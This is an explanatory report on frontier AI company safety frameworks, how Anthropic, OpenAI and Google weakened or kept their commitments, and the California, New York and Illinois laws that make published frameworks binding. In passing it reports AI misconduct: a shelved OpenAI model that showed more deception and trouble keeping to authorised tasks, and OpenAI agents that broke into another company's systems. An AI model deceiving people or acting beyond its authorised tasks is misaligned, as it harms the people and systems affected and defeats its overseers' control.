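Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but raised serious problems with using loss as a limit. For example, each company measures loss on its own private code. The same model would get a lower loss on more repetitive code, so the two companies' numbers cannot be compared.

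A second problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have applied equally to both, even though GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. Kaplan also feared that companies would respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than more pretraining.

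Independent evidence partly supports him. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, the scores of models anyone can download rose about half as fast on a broad capability index as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, even a perfectly enforced cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

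Some still defend perplexity as one measure among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate and quotes a METR researcher who thinks it is much better than counting computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. An outside body could solve the problem of private code by keeping a secret text and testing every company's models on it. Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of the OpenAI essays proposes any outside check.

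The dispute is about general capability, so it does not show that the companies would disagree about a particular model's knowledge of biology. Both companies also accept the idea of pacing development and have published figures that help competitors, which are signs of a norm forming. But their leading scientists were still debating what to measure more than three years after the first framework, and a common limit cannot work until they can tell whether a model has passed it.

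### Whether companies keep their promises

Wang and colleagues tested how well companies had kept their 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, mostly in the original wording, and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, often because the commitments were ambiguous, and the whole team then settled those cases. The disagreement is also evidence that the commitments are imprecise, because companies reading them would presumably disagree about as often.

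The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 and Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. So the norm was much stronger among the companies it was mainly meant for.

Companies mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or helped their business, but a settled norm also has to hold when following it is burdensome. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak the weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

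A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models but had not otherwise agreed to publish evidence, and some had good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The high scores are uncertain too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did.

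The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more recent and covers much more than the White House promises. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers for five of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
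| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The grades reflect the panel's judgment of what companies ought to do, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grades also cover topics such as military work and user privacy. The companies' ranking is therefore better evidence than their exact grades, and it agrees fairly well with the other ratings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also near the top in the White House scores.

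The case of xAI shows why self-reporting is weak evidence. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that xAI had published a framework and put most of it into practice. The following July the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. The company may have changed in the meantime, and the second review was more detailed, but outsiders could not have told from the framework alone whether the thresholds affected releases.

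Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks at their own expense. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 when its evidence was ambiguous. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", though again only the company can say what the pause cost. But the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so when it revised its policy that February.

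### Norms of a profession or policies of a company

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks several things that make self-governance work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, while AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users and the public. AI also lacks medicine's long history of working out what good conduct means in particular cases, and it has no proven methods for turning principles into practice. Nor does it have an equivalent to revoking a doctor's licence for misconduct.

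Medicine's record in research on human subjects was much worse than this contrast suggests. Many doctors experimented on patients without proper consent, despite their tradition and shared aim. The point about discipline is stronger, since New York's licensing authority could at least punish Chester Southam for his cancer experiments.

Software engineers have written codes of ethics, but some evidence suggests that these have little effect. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. Those participants answered no differently from the rest. The experiment tested answers to imaginary cases rather than behavior in front of colleagues, but a code with no penalty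 and little training behind it probably does not change much in an office either.

To supply what Mittelstadt found missing, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that only licensed engineers be allowed to build commercial AI products. They would need standardised training and would have to follow the profession's own technical and ethical rules, and tribunals of their peers could revoke their licences for malpractice. Sharma points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out for diagnosing and treating Covid-19. Reviews found basic errors in how the tools were trained or tested, and judged none ready for patients. Engineers who could lose their licences would have had a personal reason to refuse to sell them.

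Mittelstadt had also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, so Mittelstadt and Sharma disagree mainly about how much the rest of AI governance should depend on it. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma discusses, raises a more basic objection. Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care while the field is so new and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because its institutions would force engineers to develop the standards.

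Sharma's plan reverses the order that the norms-first view requires, because a compulsory licence needs a statute and the profession would work out its norms under that law. German data protection officers developed this way after 1977. The approach is less certain to work for frontier AI. Hundreds of people contribute to a large model, so it may be impossible to say whose malpractice made it dangerous, and executives usually decide whether to release it. A licence would help most where one engineer has to sign off on a specific test, as a structural engineer signs the plans for a bridge.

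Sharma's distinction between engineers and their employers also helps explain what kind of norm a safety framework is. In 1974 biologists stopped their own experiments, and other biologists expected them to. A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is a company policy that managers can change and that employees follow because managers tell them to. Some employees may believe in it deeply, but the document is poor evidence that they do.

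Google's abandoned pledge on weapons shows that a company can have a policy without a settled norm behind it. Management made the pledge after employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google later dismissed employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge. Wildeford allows that the reversal may have been justified. Either way, the employees' objections led to the policy but could not preserve it once management changed its mind.

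Current frameworks mostly leave this balance of power unchanged. The 2026 index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews dangerous capabilities. It also could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a deployment that senior executives want. Employees still have some influence, because they are hard to replace and can leave for a rival or speak to the press. If they came to expect certain tests wherever they worked, those tests might survive a change of policy at any one company.

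### Whether safety practices steer the law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make the more serious charge that companies use safety practices to influence the law that will govern them. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how file-sharing companies designed their software to reduce the burden of copyright law. Yew and Judge argue that AI evaluations can serve a similar purpose before the law is written. Companies that develop the tests and the if-then commitments establish themselves as the technical authorities, and regulators come to see voluntary standards as the natural approach.

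In 2024 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" in California, partly because of the "nascency" of the science of evaluation. In 2023 OpenAI had advised the US government to focus on helping such evaluations mature. Because the companies do much of the work on evaluations, they can influence when people consider the science mature enough for law.

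Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. The charge is hard to test because a technique can protect the public while also helping the company that promotes it. For example, someone who wanted to delay all regulation and someone who honestly feared a bad statute could have written the same letter to California's legislature.

Companies' responses to bills that are close to passing are better evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have done that. But the law lets developers decide how to carry out their safety measures, and Anthropic praised that flexibility. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled existing industry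 practice, while the strictest failed. Supporters of the norms-first view would expect this because legislators find it easier to require what companies have already tried, and Yew and Judge would also expect it because the companies chose which practices to try.

Published frameworks can also weaken companies' control over the debate. As Stelling and colleagues point out, once one developer commits to detailed thresholds or outside audits, its rivals find it harder to call these impractical. A legislator who combined the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would have a standard three times as demanding as the median company's, made entirely of commitments that companies had already made. A company that supported such a law would have a good answer to the charge that companies control the debate. But the 2026 index found that the positions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on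 legislation did not match their leaders' reassuring public statements about safety.

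## Safety commitments that companies weakened, dropped or kept

Some AI companies have followed their safety policies when this took considerable effort, but they have been much less willing to keep promises that might have forced them to stop while competitors continued. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company has published every version and explained most of the changes.

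### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled it on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic judged its models at the time to be ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

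Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were about to reach. It planned to test a model at least every three months, and each time the model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous. If a warning came before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would resume training only once the measures were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

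A narrow escape clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The company would first consult governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote ruled out treating a model as safe on the grounds that rivals' models were equally dangerous.

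Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The pause was therefore never permanently binding, but the company presented it as a firm promise. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally", and it called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

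### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, widened the escape clause. Previously, only an emergency could release Anthropic from its promise. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, the new wording also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

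In notes published alongside the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted some lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The lapses were minor, and outsiders would probably not have learned of them if the company hadn't disclosed them.

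Anthropic loosened its policy twice in 2025, shortly before the ASL-3 requirements first applied. In March it dropped the original policy's promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. On 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted a weapon was more likely to get around the public model's safeguards than to obtain a copy stolen by an employee. That is plausible, but a requirement does not bind a company tightly if the company can narrow it a week before it applies.

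### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic still described version 2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | To be defined later, then required of Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
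| Competitors' behaviour | Relevant only in an extreme emergency | Central to what Anthropic promises |
| Plans for future safety work | No published plan with target dates | A public roadmap of goals, which are not "hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic justified the rewrite by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

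Anthropic committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what other developers do. It also promised to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them. Neither promise to delay applies in the most worrying situation, a close race in which some developers are careless.

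Under its old policy, Anthropic was expected to protect its most capable future models against theft by governments. Version 3.0 moves roughly that level of protection into its recommendations for the industry, while Anthropic itself promises research projects on how to achieve it.

Anthropic published four more versions by July 2026, none of which restored the promise to pause. In the first, from April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in the July version it added that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but Anthropic now has to share fully unredacted reports with only 200 employees, where it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

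So far Anthropic seems to be keeping its new, softer promises. Its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covers both unreleased and public models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of the goals it had set itself, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and itself judged that the system did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such flaws.

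### Which of Anthropic's hopes came true

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it reviewed how the policy was supposed to work and what had happened. It counted three successes:

- The policy had pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, especially software that blocks dangerous questions and answers.
- OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.
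- The same ideas had influenced laws in California, New York and the EU.

The first point is convincing because staff can describe what changed inside the company. Anthropic deserves less credit for the second, because METR was promoting the idea to several developers, and governments later used the Seoul summit to set a deadline for frameworks.

The thresholds proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left it unable to show that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such trials end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure of the risk itself.

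Federal action was also slower than Anthropic had hoped, as politicians turned to competitiveness and growth. The highest safeguards seemed out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that nobody could yet achieve the top level of security and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The problem with thresholds was already affecting decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. If Anthropic had found that it could, the old policy would have required a detailed case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it still published a report on the risk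 of sabotage. Version 3.0 then replaced this threshold with a higher one.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for a company that did not expect to keep its promise:

1. It could pause anyway and fall behind.
2. It could keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding.
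3. It could drop the promise openly and offer something else.

They preferred the third. They thought the risk reports were a gain because no other developer explained in a structured way why it considered its internal models safe enough.

Williams and Freund still listed more reasons for concern than for optimism. They argued that a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on. They also warned that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. If only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, they thought the company should be campaigning much harder for regulation than it has. They concluded that whether the change is good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals respond.

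Other critics considered the rewrite a breach of trust, and Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their arguments. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly scolded a critic who had complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, and pointed to the commitment in bold type on the policy's second page. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, said he had never believed the policy.

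Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn. He said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Drake Thomas, another employee, supported the rewrite but conceded that many staff, himself included, had made the promises sound much more ironclad than was justified, and that this had been poor judgement.

The most important accusation for the norms-first view came from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If so, the promise may have helped to delay the law that could have enforced it. Thomas replied that the policy was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that the commitments worked. Both could be right, since a trial meant to prepare for a law can also give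 legislators a reason to wait. Neither offered evidence that a particular bill had failed because of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, so he was defending his own project. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He points out that METR's original proposal already allowed a company to continue if others were racing ahead, provided it said openly that continuing was no longer safe. Even Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent about this for years.

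Karnofsky also argues that the old policy was doing harm. Employees knew that if they declared that a model had passed one of the next thresholds, the company might have to stop for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were less capable, or safeguards further along, than an impartial observer might conclude. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his insider account is strong evidence against letting a company judge its own models when the answer could halt its business. A government could also respond by giving the judgement to someone else.

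He defends his own record better than he defends Anthropic's. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it would stop unilaterally, and METR's proposal does not change what Anthropic wrote in 2023. The company broke no law and announced the change before it needed to use it, which is much better than abandoning the promise just before a release. But people had relied on the promise when deciding where to work and what to support, and Anthropic benefited from their trust.

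### Google's pledge and OpenAI's clause

Google's AI principles, published in June 2018, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 the company removed the list. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

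Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, Google's pledge was easy to apply, at least to obvious weapons. No laboratory trial was needed to decide whether it allowed a missile guidance system. So Google can't plausibly have dropped the pledge because it had proved technically unworkable. The company changed its mind about what it wanted to do, as any company can when a rule is voluntary.

OpenAI loosened its promises more conditionally. Under its first framework, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In the version of 15 April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would:

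- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Escape clauses also keep careful companies from competing at a disadvantage, but when several companies have them, the whole industry's standards depend on its least careful member. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its safeguards somewhat, and a third company with a similar clause can cite both to justify lowering its own. Each company may remain slightly better than the worst, yet all of them end up less careful than they originally promised.

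### When companies held themselves back

The stronger safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are the best-documented case of a framework changing what a company did. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build blocking software into the company's products and keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless questions it had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling the model used the same protection. He believes Anthropic would not have done this as well without the policy, because teams with other priorities needed a shared goal that the company had publicly announced.

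He is less sure that it was the best use of their time. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This makes the case stronger evidence that norms can bind, because the company accepted a burden to guard against a danger it could not prove. But the burden was modest. Anthropic said it could introduce the safeguards on its own at reasonable expense, and it released the model as soon as they were ready.

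Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

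This looks like a norm working, since a company tested a finished product, disliked the result and did not sell it, but the evidence is weaker because OpenAI had other reasons to withhold the model. It was already under intense scrutiny after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, so it had strong reasons to avoid a second embarrassment. A model that deceives its users is also a worse product, and businesses routinely withdraw faulty products without needing a professional norm. A model that knows too much about pathogens, by contrast, may be just as useful to nearly every customer. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

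Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, although no promise clearly required it to. Dario Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, saying it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Earlier that month the company had activated part of its policy, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His essay proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

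Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The November pause may eventually count against both of them, but it was only days old in early December. It also covers only general release, so the company could still train new models and use them internally.

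### Whether the norms failed or matured

A revision counts as learning if a company tried a practice, found a fault and changed the practice to fix it. Much of Anthropic's rewrite meets this test. The company used its thresholds on real models for more than two years and found that they did not produce clear results. Detailed lists of safeguards for distant capabilities also proved too rigid. A legislature that had copied the 2023 policy into a statute would have copied these faults. This part of the record therefore supports the version of the norms-first view in which norms help later law.

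The promise to pause is different because Anthropic removed it before it had led to any long pause, based on a forecast of what competitors would do. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next important thresholds within two years. They therefore dropped the most burdensome promise while it was still hypothetical but becoming less so. This explanation also fits Google's case and OpenAI's clause better than learning from experience does.

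It is harder to say whether the absence of a law caused this. Karnofsky writes that the main reason was faults in the policy's design, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. But several of those faults arise because one company would have to bear the burden alone. If every developer had to stop at the same threshold, and an outside body decided when a model had reached it, Anthropic's staff would have had less reason to fear an honest answer. In its policy, Anthropic similarly recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

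A law could not have made the biology tests more conclusive or given companies security that nobody knows how to build, and an American statute would not bind developers in China. A law would also have needed the right content. California's law on frontier models was in force in February 2026 but did not prevent the promise to pause from being dropped, because companies still largely decide what their frameworks contain.

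This is a problem for supporters of the necessity version, who want a norm to become established before legislators act. The company that did most to promote this norm has concluded that it cannot keep the most demanding part, the promise to pause, on its own. If it is right, a norm of pausing may never become established without a law. Karnofsky has observed that no law has come close to requiring a pause, and laws that follow company practice will probably require the reports but not a pause.

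## California, New York and Illinois: company frameworks written into law

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring the largest frontier AI developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. None of the laws requires a developer to pause. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework and can change it later. The laws therefore make the practice of publishing frameworks legally binding, but they do not specify what a careful developer should do. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

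### The bill that failed

The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and some cheaper models that developers made by training an existing one further. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, much as a few companies were starting to do voluntarily. But the bill also contained duties that a developer could not define for itself:

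- take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and release no model that posed an unreasonable risk of them;
- keep the ability to shut a model down completely;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers, and the state would have set up a regulatory board. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, a court could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

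The shutdown rule was among the most disputed parts. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported the bill. Anthropic objected to earlier versions but concluded, after Wiener amended the bill, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

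Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills, other critics thought a fixed threshold would go out of date and could cover routine models while missing small ones trained more efficiently.

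These are reasonable objections, but they apply at least as much to the law Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would escape most of them. Gaps in coverage may matter less in a law that mainly requires disclosure, but the threshold cannot explain why Newsom accepted only one of the bills. The more important difference is that SB 53 has no shutdown rule, compulsory audit or general duty of care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry.

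### What the three laws require

After the veto, Newsom asked experts for advice, and in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines in July, and Newsom signed it in September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. METR's summary shows that the three laws are very similar apart from their reporting deadlines and the Illinois audit.

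| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Which developers have the main duties | Those with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they publish | A framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
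| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The frameworks must cover catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The cause must be a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits largely on its own, or a system that escapes its developer's control. In its report on each new model, the company summarises its risk assessments and explains how far outsiders took part. Large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks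 from models they use internally. This matters because the public cannot test unreleased models.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies these laws cover. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, all from xAI or OpenAI, were over the computing threshold in May 2026. But developers rarely publish how much computing they use, and METR lists Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to the laws.

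SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the event did not meet the law's threshold. However, the California Attorney General's Office later announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

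### From a published promise to a fine

Most laws tell a company what to do. These three mostly hold a company to what it has written about itself. In California this works in five steps:

1. The developer writes a framework. The statute lists the topics, including how the company assesses risk, works with outsiders and protects model weights, but does not prescribe the answers.
2. The developer publishes the framework on its website.
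3. It then has to do what the framework says. As DLA Piper (2026) puts it, developers must "implement, comply with, and publish" their frameworks.
4. With each new model, it reports what it did to follow the framework.
5. It reviews the framework at least once a year and may revise it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue promises that outside biologists will test every new frontier model for at least ten working days before release. A rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its model after six days of testing. Before 2026, breaking that promise would have been an embarrassment, but it is now a violation for which the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million.

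If the company also claims that the biologists had their ten days, it may commit a second violation. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains.

Someone would first have to discover the missing four days. California does not routinely inspect developers, so the case would probably start with a journalist or an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation for reporting a violation. An Illinois auditor would have access to the company's records and ought to notice without a tip. If the company were caught, bad publicity would probably hurt it more than the maximum fine, because in this example it earns more than $1 million an hour.

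In September the developer replaces its promise with one to use outside testers "where practicable". It publishes the new version and explains that the tests were keeping useful products from customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general cannot reject that explanation. The developer then lawfully releases its next model without any outside test, and an Illinois auditor would probably find that the company had followed its framework.

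If the company had foreseen its rival's launch, it could have revised the promise in May and avoided the violation in June. The fine therefore mainly penalizes departing from a promise that is still in the text, and the law does not stop companies from lowering their standards. The law still has some value, because outsiders can rely on a promise while it stands and see when it is withdrawn.

### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

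Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The state can fine the company for breaking the compliance framework. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic did not have to change the compliance framework when it dropped the promise in February 2026. Even if the promise had been in the framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a revision.

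Keeping the documents apart makes sense because a company's lawyers would want to remove the ambitious sentences from a policy if any sentence in it could lead to a fine. Privacy policies on American websites raised the same problem in the 1990s. A separate voluntary policy lets Anthropic describe what it thinks developers should do, including things it is not sure it can do itself.

The drawback is that readers have to know which document contains a promise before they can tell whether it is binding. A company can advertise its boldest commitments in a voluntary policy and include only those it can easily keep in the legal text. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat. A developer that broke its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk while claiming to follow it could probably be fined for the claim, but not for breaking the policy.

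### How audits were lost in two states and kept in a third

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, would have required independent audits. Bommasani and colleagues warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification of companies' claims. Wiener's July 2025 amendments, which his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, drew on their report. CSIS dates the addition of a third-party requirement to that month. Legislators removed it before the final vote, and developers in California now only have to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

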